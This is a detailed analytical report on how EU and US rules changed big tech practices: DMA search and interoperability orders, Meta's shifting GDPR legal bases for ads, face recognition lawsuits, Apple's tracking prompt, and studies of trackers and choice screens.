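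*The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives two possible reasons for the delay. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the cases complicated, and regulators reportedly gave Google extra time to propose solutions. Other reports blamed fear of retaliation by President Trump, whose administration has opposed enforcement of the act. EU officials denied that trade tensions affected the timing. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed, but the Commission took more than twice as long as the legal deadline allowed.

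The fine was small, at about 0.13% of the 2025 turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, or roughly 11 hours of sales. The act would have allowed a fine of about €35.6 billion. The Commission reduced the amount partly because this was one of its first decisions under the act. The Stockholm court awarded one rival damages almost three times as large as the fine.

Periodic penalties would be harder for Alphabet to ignore than the fine. At the maximum rate, they would cost the company about €49 million a day and exceed the fine in ten days.

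### What Google did by the deadline

Google changed its European search results on 8 September 2026, about two weeks before the 21 September deadline. Foo describes the new layout in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*. One specialised search service, such as Booking.com or Expedia, appears at the top. Two others follow with fewer details, and below them is a row of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order.

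This change is visible in travel searches. Screenshots collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2026) show a module of several booking sites in place of Google's usual list of hotels, and a hotel map that no longer leads to Google Maps.

Other parts of the page changed much less. On 26 September, five days after the deadline, the Initiative for Neutral Search compared live results with examples from the Commission's decision. *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the group still found Google's paid shopping box, with no equivalent format for a rival comparison service. Google's row of travel ads still appeared at the top of searches for things to do, and its sports and translation modules above other websites.

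The Initiative represents more than 150 companies, associations and civil society groups, many of which compete with Google, and it checked only a few modules. But its evidence is easy to verify. Januschewsky, a communications consultant, ran the Brussels travel search himself on 30 September and found the same ads. By that date, he had found no public reaction from the Commission to the missed features.

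Januschewsky argues that Google kept its preferential treatment wherever it earns money. The shopping and travel ads fit this explanation, but sports scores and translations earn little directly, so revenue can't fully explain what Google kept. A simpler pattern is that Google made the changes the European Commission had already approved. In July the Commission described Google's proposals for free shopping, hotel and flight results as "substantial progress towards compliance", but it was still assessing the proposals for shopping ads and sports.

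The case is therefore a partial reversal at best. The free travel results look like real change, but the paid shopping box grew directly out of the practice Foundem complained about in 2009. The decision also doesn't cover Google's AI-written answers, AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the Commission is still discussing with Google how the same principles should apply to them.

### Specification decisions on search data and the iPhone

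The DMA's quickest orders have come from specification decisions. Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this, and it adopted a binding decision less than six months later, on 16 July. AI chatbots that offer search can also receive the data, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026).

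Access has been slow even though the order came quickly. The duty has applied since March 2024, so almost two years passed before the Commission began to specify it. According to the European Commission (2026), Google must start sharing data in January 2027, and users will benefit from a parallel decision on opening Android to rival AI services only from July 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on its preliminary findings against Google* (2026) records that Google challenged the data-sharing decision in court on 28 September. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the duty. Google objects to both orders on privacy grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*.

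Apple went through the same procedure earlier. The iPhone has long worked better with Apple's own watches and headphones than with other firms', which gives iPhone owners a reason to buy Apple accessories. Article 6(7) of the act requires Apple to give other firms free access to the same iPhone features that its own devices use. In September 2024 the Commission opened two specification proceedings, and in March 2025 it ordered Apple to open nine features, including notifications on watches, quick pairing and direct file transfers, with deadlines for each feature, many of them in 2026. Apple challenged the decision in court but began testing notifications on other firms' watches and quick pairing for their accessories in late 2025.

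This approach resembles how the Commission eventually got Microsoft to share server information, except that the first order includes the technical details, instead of these coming after years of argument about what the order meant. That leaves less room for nominal compliance. But each decision covers only the features the Commission thought to name, and the Commission must rely on the company for much of the engineering knowledge.

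#### The features Apple withheld

Apple has responded to the interoperability rules partly by keeping new features out of Europe. It delayed Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones by about five months, until spring 2025. Later that year, it delayed live translation through AirPods by about three months. iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, was still unavailable in the EU a year after its American launch. The most recent dispute is over a delay to Apple's Siri AI, which Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) credits with making the act a consumer issue.

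Apple says it would have to open such features to other companies' devices, and that it can't always do so without putting users' privacy at risk. The act does not ban the features, but it does require equal treatment. Apple can comply by giving everyone access or by withholding the features from everyone, including its own customers. In late 2025, for example, Apple said it would stop iPhones in the EU from automatically passing Wi-Fi details to Apple Watches, one of the functions it would otherwise have had to share.

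Some features arrived after a few months, which suggests that at least some of the obstacles were solvable. Their arrival doesn't show whether Apple needed the time or delayed them to pressure the Commission. Either way, a company that withholds a feature in Europe loses the advantage it would have had over rivals there, so the order still has some effect.

#### The challenge to Apple's gatekeeper status

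All of Apple's duties depend on its designation, which it also challenged. On 8 July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge over the App Store and iOS, the iPhone's operating system. South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026) reports that the court also found Apple's action over iMessage inadmissible. The Commission had already decided in 2024 not to designate iMessage.

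Apple can still appeal on points of law, and it continues to call the act unlawful and disproportionate. The ruling came almost three years after designation, and Apple had to comply throughout. But in the American Epic case, the order did not take effect until Apple's appeals had ended. Requiring compliance during litigation is probably an important reason the DMA works quickly, though it matters only if a company changes its product while it litigates.

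### Messaging between WhatsApp and other apps

Messaging has the opposite problem, in that a gatekeeper opens its service and hardly anyone uses the access. People choose WhatsApp largely because their friends use it. Article 7 of the DMA is meant to weaken this advantage by letting users of other apps exchange messages with WhatsApp users. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, must connect any qualifying provider that asks. The act phases in the features, starting with messages and files between two people, then group chats, and finally calls four years after designation. Encryption must remain as strong as before.

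The Digital Markets Act (DMA) duty to make WhatsApp interoperable with other messaging apps began to apply in March 2024. In November 2025, Meta announced WhatsApp's first such connections in Europe, with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. That was 4.9 years after the Commission proposed the DMA and 20 months after the compliance date. WhatsApp users must opt in to receive messages from either app.

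Signal and Threema, two established messaging apps that might have made interoperability useful, declined to connect with Meta's messaging services because they thought it would weaken their users' privacy. An app that competes on privacy has little to gain from passing messages through a company its users wanted to avoid. Meta's technical terms may have discouraged other apps, but obstruction does not fully explain these two refusals.

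Meta did give up its closed network in the legal sense, so this is arguably a reversal without its intended effect. We can infer little from this about whether Meta would accept a change that threatened WhatsApp's position, because two small apps don't threaten it.

### The common charger

The clearest European reversal concerned phone chargers and did not involve the rules for gatekeepers. In 2009 phone companies used some 30 kinds of charger. Under pressure from the Commission, the largest companies, including Apple, signed a voluntary agreement to adopt a common connector, micro-USB. Most did, but Apple used a provision that let companies offer an adapter instead. In 2012 it introduced its own Lightning connector, for which accessory makers paid it licence fees.

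The agreement lapsed in 2014, and attempts to replace it with another voluntary one failed. The Commission proposed a directive in September 2021, and the EU adopted it in November 2022. It required new phones to have a USB-C port from 28 December 2024. Apple had argued that a mandatory port would hold back innovation, but it switched to USB-C worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline. It stopped selling its remaining Lightning iPhones in most of the EU when the deadline arrived.

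The order came 1.2 years after the bill, and the change came 2.0 years after the bill. The change came about 14 years after the voluntary agreement, which shows how little Apple had to do while compliance was optional.

Several features made this order hard to evade. Anyone can check whether a phone has a USB-C port without access to internal documents or algorithms. The law also set a fast-charging standard and required any additional charging system to leave that standard fully working, so Apple could not comply in name only with a USB-C port that charged slowly unless the customer bought Apple's cable. And a company could not treat the penalty as a cost of doing business, because it could not legally put a new phone without the port on the EU market.

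The directive applies only to phones that charge by cable, so Apple could still have avoided it by building a phone with no port. It has not done so, presumably because many customers would dislike that.

Producing a different iPhone for Europe would also have been expensive, but software is much easier to vary by country. Google said its September changes would not affect users outside the EU, and Apple can switch a feature off in Europe without changing the American version. Hardware rules may therefore spread further than orders about search results or app stores.

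But Apple had little to lose from the charger rule. It already used USB-C on its laptops and many iPads, and its licence fees for Lightning accessories were trivial compared with its App Store commission or Google's search advertising revenue. The case is good evidence that a simple, checkable rule can work quickly, but weaker evidence that such a rule would succeed against a company's main source of income.

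### Disagreement over what the DMA has achieved

BEUC, a federation of national consumer groups partly funded by the EU, published *Cosmetic compliance* on 17 November 2026. The paper summarises evidence BEUC gave the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026, and concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft all probably still violate the act too often for consumers to benefit fully.

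According to BEUC, most gatekeepers use interface designs that discourage people from choosing alternatives, and several resist the duties that affect their core business. Its examples of this resistance include Apple on interoperability, Amazon on price controls, Meta on consent to use personal data, and Alphabet on self-preferencing. This contrasts with the charger rule, where compliance was cheap.

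These are one campaigning organisation's allegations, and the Commission has not confirmed most of them. The evidence also predates the July decisions and Google's new search layout, so it can't show whether either worked. The Commission gives a more favourable account, at least of Google, but it has an interest in presenting its law as effective. On the day of the fines, The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that Google was likely to avoid further penalties because regulators saw good progress.

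Google and Apple say the rules make their products worse. According to Google, earlier DMA changes cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, and the September layout reduces the quality of its search engine more than any previous change. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind this warning comes from Google.

Google published data from one experiment, in which it replaced its hotel features with plain links for some European users in 2024. These users took longer to find hotels, and more of them gave up. Hotels lost over 10% of their traffic from Google, while booking sites' traffic stayed about the same. But the test removed useful features without giving rivals the prominent modules that Google introduced in 2026, so it provides little evidence about the new layout.

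The complaint about hotels still deserves serious attention, because equal treatment among search services could leave hotels more dependent on another dominant platform. Hotels pay no commission on direct bookings, and Booking.com, a likely beneficiary of the new layout, belongs to a company that the Commission has also designated as a gatekeeper.

The Commission let Google comply either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing that prominence altogether. Google therefore shares responsibility for any loss of quality caused by removing features instead of extending them to others. Determining how much users lose, and whether rivals gain enough to justify that loss, will require measurements that Google does not control.

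## Privacy law and the business of personal data

Meta earns most of its money by using personal data to choose which ads to show people. In 2023, about $31 billion of its $135 billion revenue came from Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using that data. Regulators and courts have rejected two of the legal bases Meta chose and its first version of a third, but Meta has shown personalised ads in Europe throughout.

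### Meta's changing legal grounds

#### Contract

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Shortly before, Facebook rewrote its terms to make personalised ads part of the service it promised its users. Facebook argued that it needed users' data to perform this contract, so it could use the data once they accepted the terms. Users who refused the terms had to leave the service. On the day the law took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Google over what it called "forced consent".

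The Facebook complaint went to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) because Meta has its EU headquarters in Ireland. In October 2021 the DPC circulated a draft decision that accepted the contract argument and proposed a fine of at most €36 million for poor transparency. Other national authorities objected, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the authorities settle such disagreements. In December 2022 the Board found that Meta had no valid legal basis. The DPC had to follow that finding, and in January 2023 it announced fines totalling €390 million for Facebook and Instagram and gave Meta three months to comply.

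The order came 4.6 years after the complaint, and Meta kept using data for ads in the meantime. The part of the complaint about sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, took even longer. The Board had also told the DPC to investigate Meta's use of this data, but the DPC sued the Board instead and lost in January 2025, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

#### Legitimate interests

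In April 2023 Meta changed its legal basis for targeted advertising to its own "legitimate interests". Users could now object through an online form, and Meta would then target them only by broad categories such as age and location. Meta's targeting did not change for users who did not find and complete the form.

Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for personalised ads for seven months. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not use that basis to personalise ads without consent. The ruling came from a German competition case rather than from the complaints of the privacy group noyb. Ten days later Norway's data protection authority used an urgent procedure to ban the practice in Norway for three months, and then fined Meta one million kroner (roughly €90,000) a day. In October the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's Data Protection Commission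 to extend the ban across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area.

#### Consent or pay

The Court had also mentioned that people who refuse tracking should get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta relied on this wording. From November 2023, it made Europeans choose between accepting tracking for personalised ads and paying €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone, to avoid it.

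BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) describes the new model as mainly a response to the DMA, which was about to apply. The court ruling and the Norwegian ban came at the same time, so it is hard to say which of the three led Meta to adopt it.

The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who do not consent to having their data combined. In 2024 the European Commission told Meta that offering users only a paid subscription or personalised ads did not meet this requirement. That November, Meta cut the subscription price and added a free option with "less personalised ads", which it selects mainly by age, gender, location and what the person is viewing at the time. Users of this option also see ad breaks they cannot skip.

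Users reached the new option only after choosing ads over a subscription. According to BEUC, a screen before it told them they were "all set", so most people probably never saw the option.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million over the original model, equal to less than three days of Meta's 2023 European revenue. In June the Commission warned that daily fines could follow (Wani, *Meta to Give EU Users a Choice on Personalised Ads*). Meta made small changes that month and agreed to larger ones in December. The European Commission (2025) called the result the first effective choice of this kind on Meta's social networks.

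#### The present position

Meta introduced the latest version in January 2026. BEUC tested it and found that Meta had dropped the "all set" screen but changed little else. The less personalised option still comes second, after the choice about paying, and still has the ad breaks. The new design also appears to carry over each user's earlier setting, which for most people would be full personalisation.

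BEUC wants the Commission to impose periodic penalties. According to The Current, the Commission has been more positive, calling the option "a very good step forward" while it monitors how many people use it. Meta's court challenges to the EDPB's advertising decisions were still unresolved in May 2026, when the Board published *Clarity in action* (2026).

| From | Legal ground | What stopped | What continued |
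|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract | Nothing | Personalised ads for all users |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interests | Most targeting of people who filed an objection | Personalised ads for everyone else |
| November 2023 | Consent, or a subscription | Use of subscribers' data for ads | Personalised ads for everyone who did not pay |
| November 2024 | Consent, with a less personalised option | Most targeting of people who found the option | Full personalisation by default |
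| January 2026 | The same, with a clearer choice | Probably targeting of somewhat more people | Full personalisation for those who accept or keep it |

This is at best a partial reversal, 7.6 years after the complaint. Meta can no longer personalise ads without asking, and people who refuse can keep using its services for free. The earlier changes do not seem to have cost it much. Its European revenue rose from about $27 billion in 2022 to $31 billion in 2023, the year it lost its first two legal grounds, although the wider advertising market was also recovering. But Meta told investors in 2025 that further changes to the less personalised option could significantly reduce its European revenue. The share of users who now choose that option would be the best evidence of real change.

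### Children's videos on YouTube

An American case about data and advertising ended much sooner. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting the children's personal data. Since 2013, the data covered has included the identifiers that advertisers use to follow people between websites. YouTube used such identifiers to target ads on children's channels. It said its site was for people aged 13 and over, while telling toy companies how popular it was with children.

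In April 2018 more than 20 consumer and privacy groups complained to the FTC about YouTube. In September 2019 YouTube's owner, Google, settled with the FTC and New York State for $170 million and agreed to make channel owners identify videos aimed at children.

In January 2020, YouTube stopped personalising ads on all videos labelled as made for children, whoever was watching, rather than try to collect consent from millions of parents. It also turned off comments and some other features on those videos. The order took 1.4 years and the change 1.7 years.

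The label is the weak point because YouTube relies partly on channel owners to apply it, and an owner can earn more by leaving it off. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had mislabelled some of its YouTube videos, allowing personalised ads to appear on them. However, the FTC can pursue channel owners as well as the platform, which gives thousands of businesses a reason to label their videos correctly.

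### Facebook's face recognition

In 2010 Facebook began scanning users' photos and suggesting the names of the people in them. To do this, it stored a numerical template of each person's face. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting face scans. People whose rights under the act are violated can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, without proving further harm.

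Illinois users sued Facebook over face recognition in April 2015. The class eventually included about seven million people, so Facebook risked damages of at least $7 billion. It offered $550 million in January 2020 and raised this to $650 million after the judge questioned the amount. The settlement, which the court approved in February 2021, also required Facebook to turn off face recognition for users who had not agreed to it and to delete the face templates of class members who did not consent.

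In November 2021 Facebook went further than the settlement required, shutting down the whole system and saying it would delete more than a billion people's templates worldwide (Ortutay, 2021). The case took 5.9 years to reach an order and 6.6 years to produce the change. That was slower than the first order against Meta's advertising, but the change was far more complete.

It is less certain that the lawsuit caused the shutdown. The company blamed growing public concern and the lack of clear rules, according to Hunton (2021). By then it had settled in Illinois and could have continued with users who consented. Still, every other state was free to pass or enforce a similar law. Texas sued in February 2022, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The threat of further claims was probably one reason for the shutdown, but not the only one.

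#### Whether face recognition has come back

Facebook had switched off name suggestions in Europe once before, in 2012, after an audit by the Irish regulator. It brought them back in 2018 for users who opted in.

Since the 2021 shutdown, Meta has reintroduced face recognition for other purposes. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Meta was testing it to catch scam ads that use celebrities' faces, and to let people locked out of an account prove their identity with a video selfie. Engadget's *Meta is bringing new facial recognition tools* reports that Meta extended these tools to the UK, the EU and South Korea in 2025, and also uses face recognition to find accounts that impersonate public figures. These uses are narrower than the one Meta shut down, and some protect users.

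In February 2026 reporters revealed that Meta planned to go much further with its camera glasses, by adding a feature called Name Tag that would let wearers identify people they look at. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* describes an internal memo in favour of launching it in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be busy with other issues. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC and state officials to block the feature (EPIC (2026)).

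In June WIRED found working face-recognition code in the app that controls Meta's smart glasses. According to *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, the code compares the faces a wearer sees with a database on the phone, sends a notification when it finds a match, and saves unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending". The app was on 50 million phones, and the code had been there since January, while Meta said it had made no final decision. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report but denied that the two were connected (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

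The original reversal has therefore held for photo tagging, but less than five years later Meta came close to releasing something more intrusive. Publicity stopped it, at least temporarily, without an order from any authority. More lawsuits are under way. On 4 September 2026, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026) filed a class action in Illinois accusing Meta of using Facebook and Instagram photos to develop face recognition and generative AI without consent.

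In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for Meta in a biometric privacy lawsuit over photos of people without Facebook accounts because it found that the numerical "face signatures" were not biometric identifiers, according to Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users*. That year Illinois also limited each person to one award of damages. Its courts had previously allowed a separate claim for every scan.

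### How often GDPR complaints lead to action

Meta's advertising case is famous partly because it led to an order at all. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) used the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023. The 1.3% figure is an average across national authorities and covers both complaints and investigations the authorities began themselves. National rates ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, with Ireland at 0.26%.

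The 1.3% does not measure how often challenges to entrenched practices succeed. Many complaints concern a single unanswered request or a neighbour's camera, and some have no merit. The figure also excludes orders without a fine and cases in which a firm changed its conduct to end the matter.

Fines are a poor measure in other ways too. In 2025 Slovakia issued 542 fines averaging less than €900, while Ireland issued four worth a total of €531 million. The EDPB table that gives these figures lists 2,161 fines across 30 countries, totaling €1.16 billion, and Ireland and France account for 88% of that amount. Fines may also take years to collect. noyb credits its own complaints with €2 billion in fines since 2018, but authorities have not yet collected many of them because of appeals.

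Figures for cross-border cases are more useful to a forecaster because these cases more often involve large firms. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that 87% of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland were about eight large technology companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission settled 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", usually an agreement with the person who complained (ICCL (2023)). Such an agreement might give one person their data while leaving the practice in place for everyone else.

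In 2025 authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases and issued 572 final decisions through their shared procedure. One case can lead to several decisions, so the higher number of decisions does not necessarily mean that the backlog is shrinking. A final decision can also dismiss a complaint rather than uphold it. The EDPB has not had to settle a dispute between authorities for two years, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board regards this as a sign of growing agreement, but it could also mean that the authorities are attempting fewer contentious cases.

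#### How long complaints take

No official figure gives the typical time from a GDPR complaint to a change in a company's practice. Cases brought by noyb give a rough idea, but they are probably slower than average because it chooses important targets and disputed legal questions.

noyb's most useful sample is a set of 101 nearly identical complaints from August 2020 about websites that sent visitors' data to the United States through Google or Facebook tools. Three years later, 73 were still pending, according to noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023). noyb had won nine, partly won three, lost one and withdrawn five. Authorities had simply closed the other ten, mostly because the website had stopped using the tool, so a count of fines or orders can miss real change.

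Simple complaints can take just as long. Austria's authority has a legal deadline of six months, but noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* reports that three years is common even for an unlawful cookie banner. The same authority took more than six years to order YouTube to give one user a full copy of their data. In France, a complaint about the cookie banner on Vanity Fair's website led to a €750,000 fine after almost six years.

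Cross-border cases take more steps, because the lead authority has to share its draft and respond to objections from other countries. A new regulation on these procedures applies from April 2027 and sets a standard limit of 15 months for an investigation, with extensions for complex cases. noyb doubts that it will help much and thinks it may make the process more complicated. Some scepticism is justified, since Austria's authority regularly missed the deadline it already had.

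The rules themselves may also become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which noyb argues would exempt many data brokers and advertising companies. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal, but if they do, the rules that some complaints rely on could change before those complaints are decided.

### Apple's tracking prompt

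The fastest change to the tracking business came from Apple rather than a regulator. In April 2021, ten months after announcing the rule, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other firms' apps and websites. Most users refused. Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, more than twenty times the fines Ireland announced against it in January 2023.

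Apple could do this because it controlled the technology advertisers depended on. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, which lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple's software now withholds that identifier unless the user agrees, so Apple does not have to investigate each app to enforce this part of the rule. It can also remove apps from the App Store for breaking its rules. A data protection authority would have to find the violation, prove it and defend its decision in court, while the company continued to collect data.

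Apple also wrote the question that asks users for permission to track them. Developers can add a sentence explaining why they want to track someone, but they cannot hide the refusal button or put it on a later screen.

The prompt does not restrict what Meta learns from people's activity inside Facebook and Instagram, and some companies found other ways to recognise phones. Researchers have measured how much tracking fell.

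#### The antitrust complaints

Advertising groups complained to France's competition authority about Apple's tracking prompt in October 2020, before it had appeared. The authority refused to suspend the prompt and did not object to the aim of protecting privacy, but it fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. Its main complaint was that users could refuse tracking once but had to agree twice, because Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law and developers needed another of their own. Apple had also treated its own apps more favourably. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million on similar grounds in December 2025.

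Apple also sells advertising, and its definition of tracking covers only data combined with other companies' data, so its own ads did not need the prompt. This suggests that Apple had more than one reason to introduce the rule, though the privacy benefit may still have been real.

A company can also withdraw a private rule whenever it wants. In October 2025 Apple said that it might have to withdraw the prompt in Europe because of the antitrust cases. In January 2020 Google promised to phase out third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people between websites, in its Chrome browser within two years. It repeatedly delayed the plan, partly because the UK's competition authority feared that it would strengthen Google's own advertising business, and had abandoned it by April 2025. A private rule is unlikely unless a company both controls access to a technology and stands to gain from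 restricting it.

### Whether engineered consent makes privacy law fail

Critics of privacy law often argue, with good evidence, that a company can get consent for almost anything by designing the request well. According to noyb, more than 99.9% of users agree to tracking when a news site asks them to choose between consenting and paying. In a noyb survey, only about two in ten people said they agreed with companies collecting and analysing their data. About nine in ten chose consent when the alternative was to pay, but when the survey added a third option, ads without tracking, seven in ten chose that. noyb campaigns against these systems, and people may not behave as they say in surveys, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

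The fee a company charges users to refuse tracking has little to do with the revenue the company loses. noyb cites research which found that tracking earns publishers €0.24 per user per month, while a paying user brings in €3.24. Apple's 27% fee on outside purchases similarly kept the required alternative available but made it unattractive.

However, Apple's tracking prompt was also a request for consent, and most people refused. Apple had designed that request, rather than the companies that wanted the data. A regulator can sometimes control the design too. In January 2022 France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million against Google and €60 million against Facebook because refusing cookies took several clicks and accepting them took one. It gave each company three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. Google began adding a "Reject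 all" button that April and extended it across Europe. The authority could act without going through Ireland because it used a separate law on cookies.

Consent is therefore a weak safeguard mainly when the firm that wants the data designs the choice and officials review each version only after it has been in use. Meta's advertising closely fits this description.

Other rules give companies less freedom to design how they comply. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, bans online platforms from using personal data to target ads at minors, even if the minors consent. TikTok stopped personalising ads for European teenagers in July 2023, a month before the ban applied to the largest platforms.

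The Illinois law allows consent, but a company that failed to ask for it properly cannot fix past violations with a better form, because it already owes damages to each person. Facebook faced potential damages of at least $7 billion in Illinois alone, more than twice the maximum GDPR fine at the time, which was about $2.8 billion based on its 2019 turnover. It paid far less than either amount, so the threat of damages seems to have mattered more than the payment.

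Each delay in the table runs from the first lawsuit, complaint or bill, except the one for Google's cookie banner, which runs from the French authority's inspection in June 2021.

| Case | Room for engineered consent | Years to order | Years to change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's personalised ads, EU | Large | 4.6 | 7.6 (partial) | Users can refuse for free, but with ad breaks |
| YouTube, children's videos | Small | 1.4 | 1.7 | Real change |
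| Facebook, photo tagging | Some, but with damages for past scans | 5.9 | 6.6 | Real change, though other uses have returned |
| Google, cookie banner | Small once the order set the design | 0.6 | 0.9 | Real change to the banner |
| TikTok, ads to teenagers, EU | None | 1.8 | 2.6 | Real change |

The table supports the idea that firm rules work better than consent, but the cases also differ in how much money was involved. Photo tagging earned Facebook little directly, and ads on children's videos were only part of YouTube's $15 billion advertising revenue in 2019. Meta was defending almost its whole European business, and would probably have fought a flat ban much harder than TikTok fought the ban on ads to teenagers. Norway's temporary ban is the closest test. Meta kept running the ads and incurred daily fines until it had a consent model ready, so even a flat ban needs a penalty larger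 than the income it puts at risk.

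## Before-and-after studies of what the rules changed

Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without a rule to tell whether it reduced tracking, led users to switch to rivals or lowered prices, because a firm's new terms don't show these effects. Some compare the same websites or prices before and after the rule. Others compare the change in Europe with the change over the same months in countries without the rule, or randomly assign people to groups. Most of these studies measure a rule's intended effect, and the ones on tracking also show whether websites changed their behaviour at all.

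### Trackers after the GDPR

Most websites load code from outside companies (vendors) that sell ads, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors use cookies to recognise people. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) counted the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites. Their software opened each homepage through a French connection, so that the site would treat it as a visitor protected by the GDPR, and recorded every outside company the page contacted. They ran it just before the law took effect in May 2018 and 13 more times by early December.

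A week after the law took effect, the average website used about 15% fewer vendors, down from 14.5 to 12.4. Most of the fall came within days of the deadline. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its old level. The use of advertising vendors fell by 24% at first and was still down 6% in December.

Google lost much less than its competitors. Websites that had used both Google's ad platform and another ad vendor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. The combined share of the two largest advertising vendors rose from 18.7% to 21.7%. A standard index of concentration, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares (a monopoly scores 10,000), rose by 17% across all vendors, from 146 to 171. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%. The overall increase had disappeared by December, though advertising remained about 6% more concentrated.

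Google's gain probably came from website owners deciding which vendors to keep. Engineered consent does not seem to explain it, since concentration rose by 17% even on websites without a tool for cookie notices or consent, compared with 20% on those with one.

Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. At that rate, the average website would have had about 15 vendors by December. Johnson and colleagues estimated 14.6, so a small part of the drop may have lasted. They had no clean control group, because websites outside Europe also changed how they treated visitors. Competition Policy International's *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* summarises a study that followed 110,000 websites for 18 months and found cuts even on websites with audiences outside the EU. In that study too, Google gained share while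 most other vendors lost it.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares publishers inside and outside the EU. The number of trackers grew in both groups, but more slowly in the EU. The average EU publisher had about four fewer trackers (14.8%) than it would have had without the GDPR. If the law also led publishers outside the EU to use fewer trackers, the true effect was larger.

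These results are partly compatible, since a website can return to its old number of trackers and still have fewer than it would have had otherwise. But the 2024 paper reports no increase in concentration and no significant fall in advertising trackers, the category that fell most in the earlier study. Google's gain in the first weeks is well supported, but a lasting gain from the GDPR is much less certain.

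Phone apps changed even less. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) reports that the average app in the UK Google Play store contained trackers from about as many outside companies after the law as before, and that 15% of apps still had trackers from more than ten companies.

Websites cut vendors when they feared penalties, and may have added them back because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The rebound could also reflect the industry's ordinary growth, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

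### Choice screens on phones

Google used to require makers of Android phones to install its search engine if they wanted its app store. Competition authorities in the EU, Russia and Turkey ruled against these contracts, and each place got a different remedy. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares the change in Google's share of mobile searches in each place with the change in countries that had no remedy.

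| Place | Remedy | Who it reached | Fall in Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Choice screen from 2020 | People setting up new Android devices | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Russia | Choice screen from 2017 | People with new or existing Android devices | More than 10 points |
| Turkey | Phone makers could choose another default | Buyers of phones whose makers did so | More than 10 points |

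The Russian screen reached more people, and it offered Yandex, a local search engine many of them already knew. Yandex also had the money and motivation to compete for users in Turkey. Most European countries had no comparable rival. In Europe, search engines also had to bid at first for a place on the screen, so the most popular alternative to Google could be missing from it.

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), an earlier version of the paper with somewhat different estimates, simulated two improvements to the European screen: showing it on every Android device and always including Google's strongest local rival. Each would have reduced Google's share by about 3 points, leaving Google dominant.

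This design assumes Google's share would otherwise have moved in parallel in all the countries, so any other event in one of them can distort the result. In Turkey, for example, Google removed its shopping service from search results in the same year the new phone contracts took effect.

The DMA's browser choice screens, introduced in March 2024, are a better test of how much it matters who sees the screen, because Apple and Google applied the same rule differently. Apple showed its screen to existing iPhone users when they opened Safari, and later showed a revised version to people who still had Safari as their default. Google showed its screen mainly on new devices.

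Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared daily use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others from 2022 to 2025. From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on Apple devices than it would have been without choice screens, and 12% higher on Android. In the first month, the increase was only about 12% on Apple devices and there was none on Android, so an early evaluation would have missed most of the effect.

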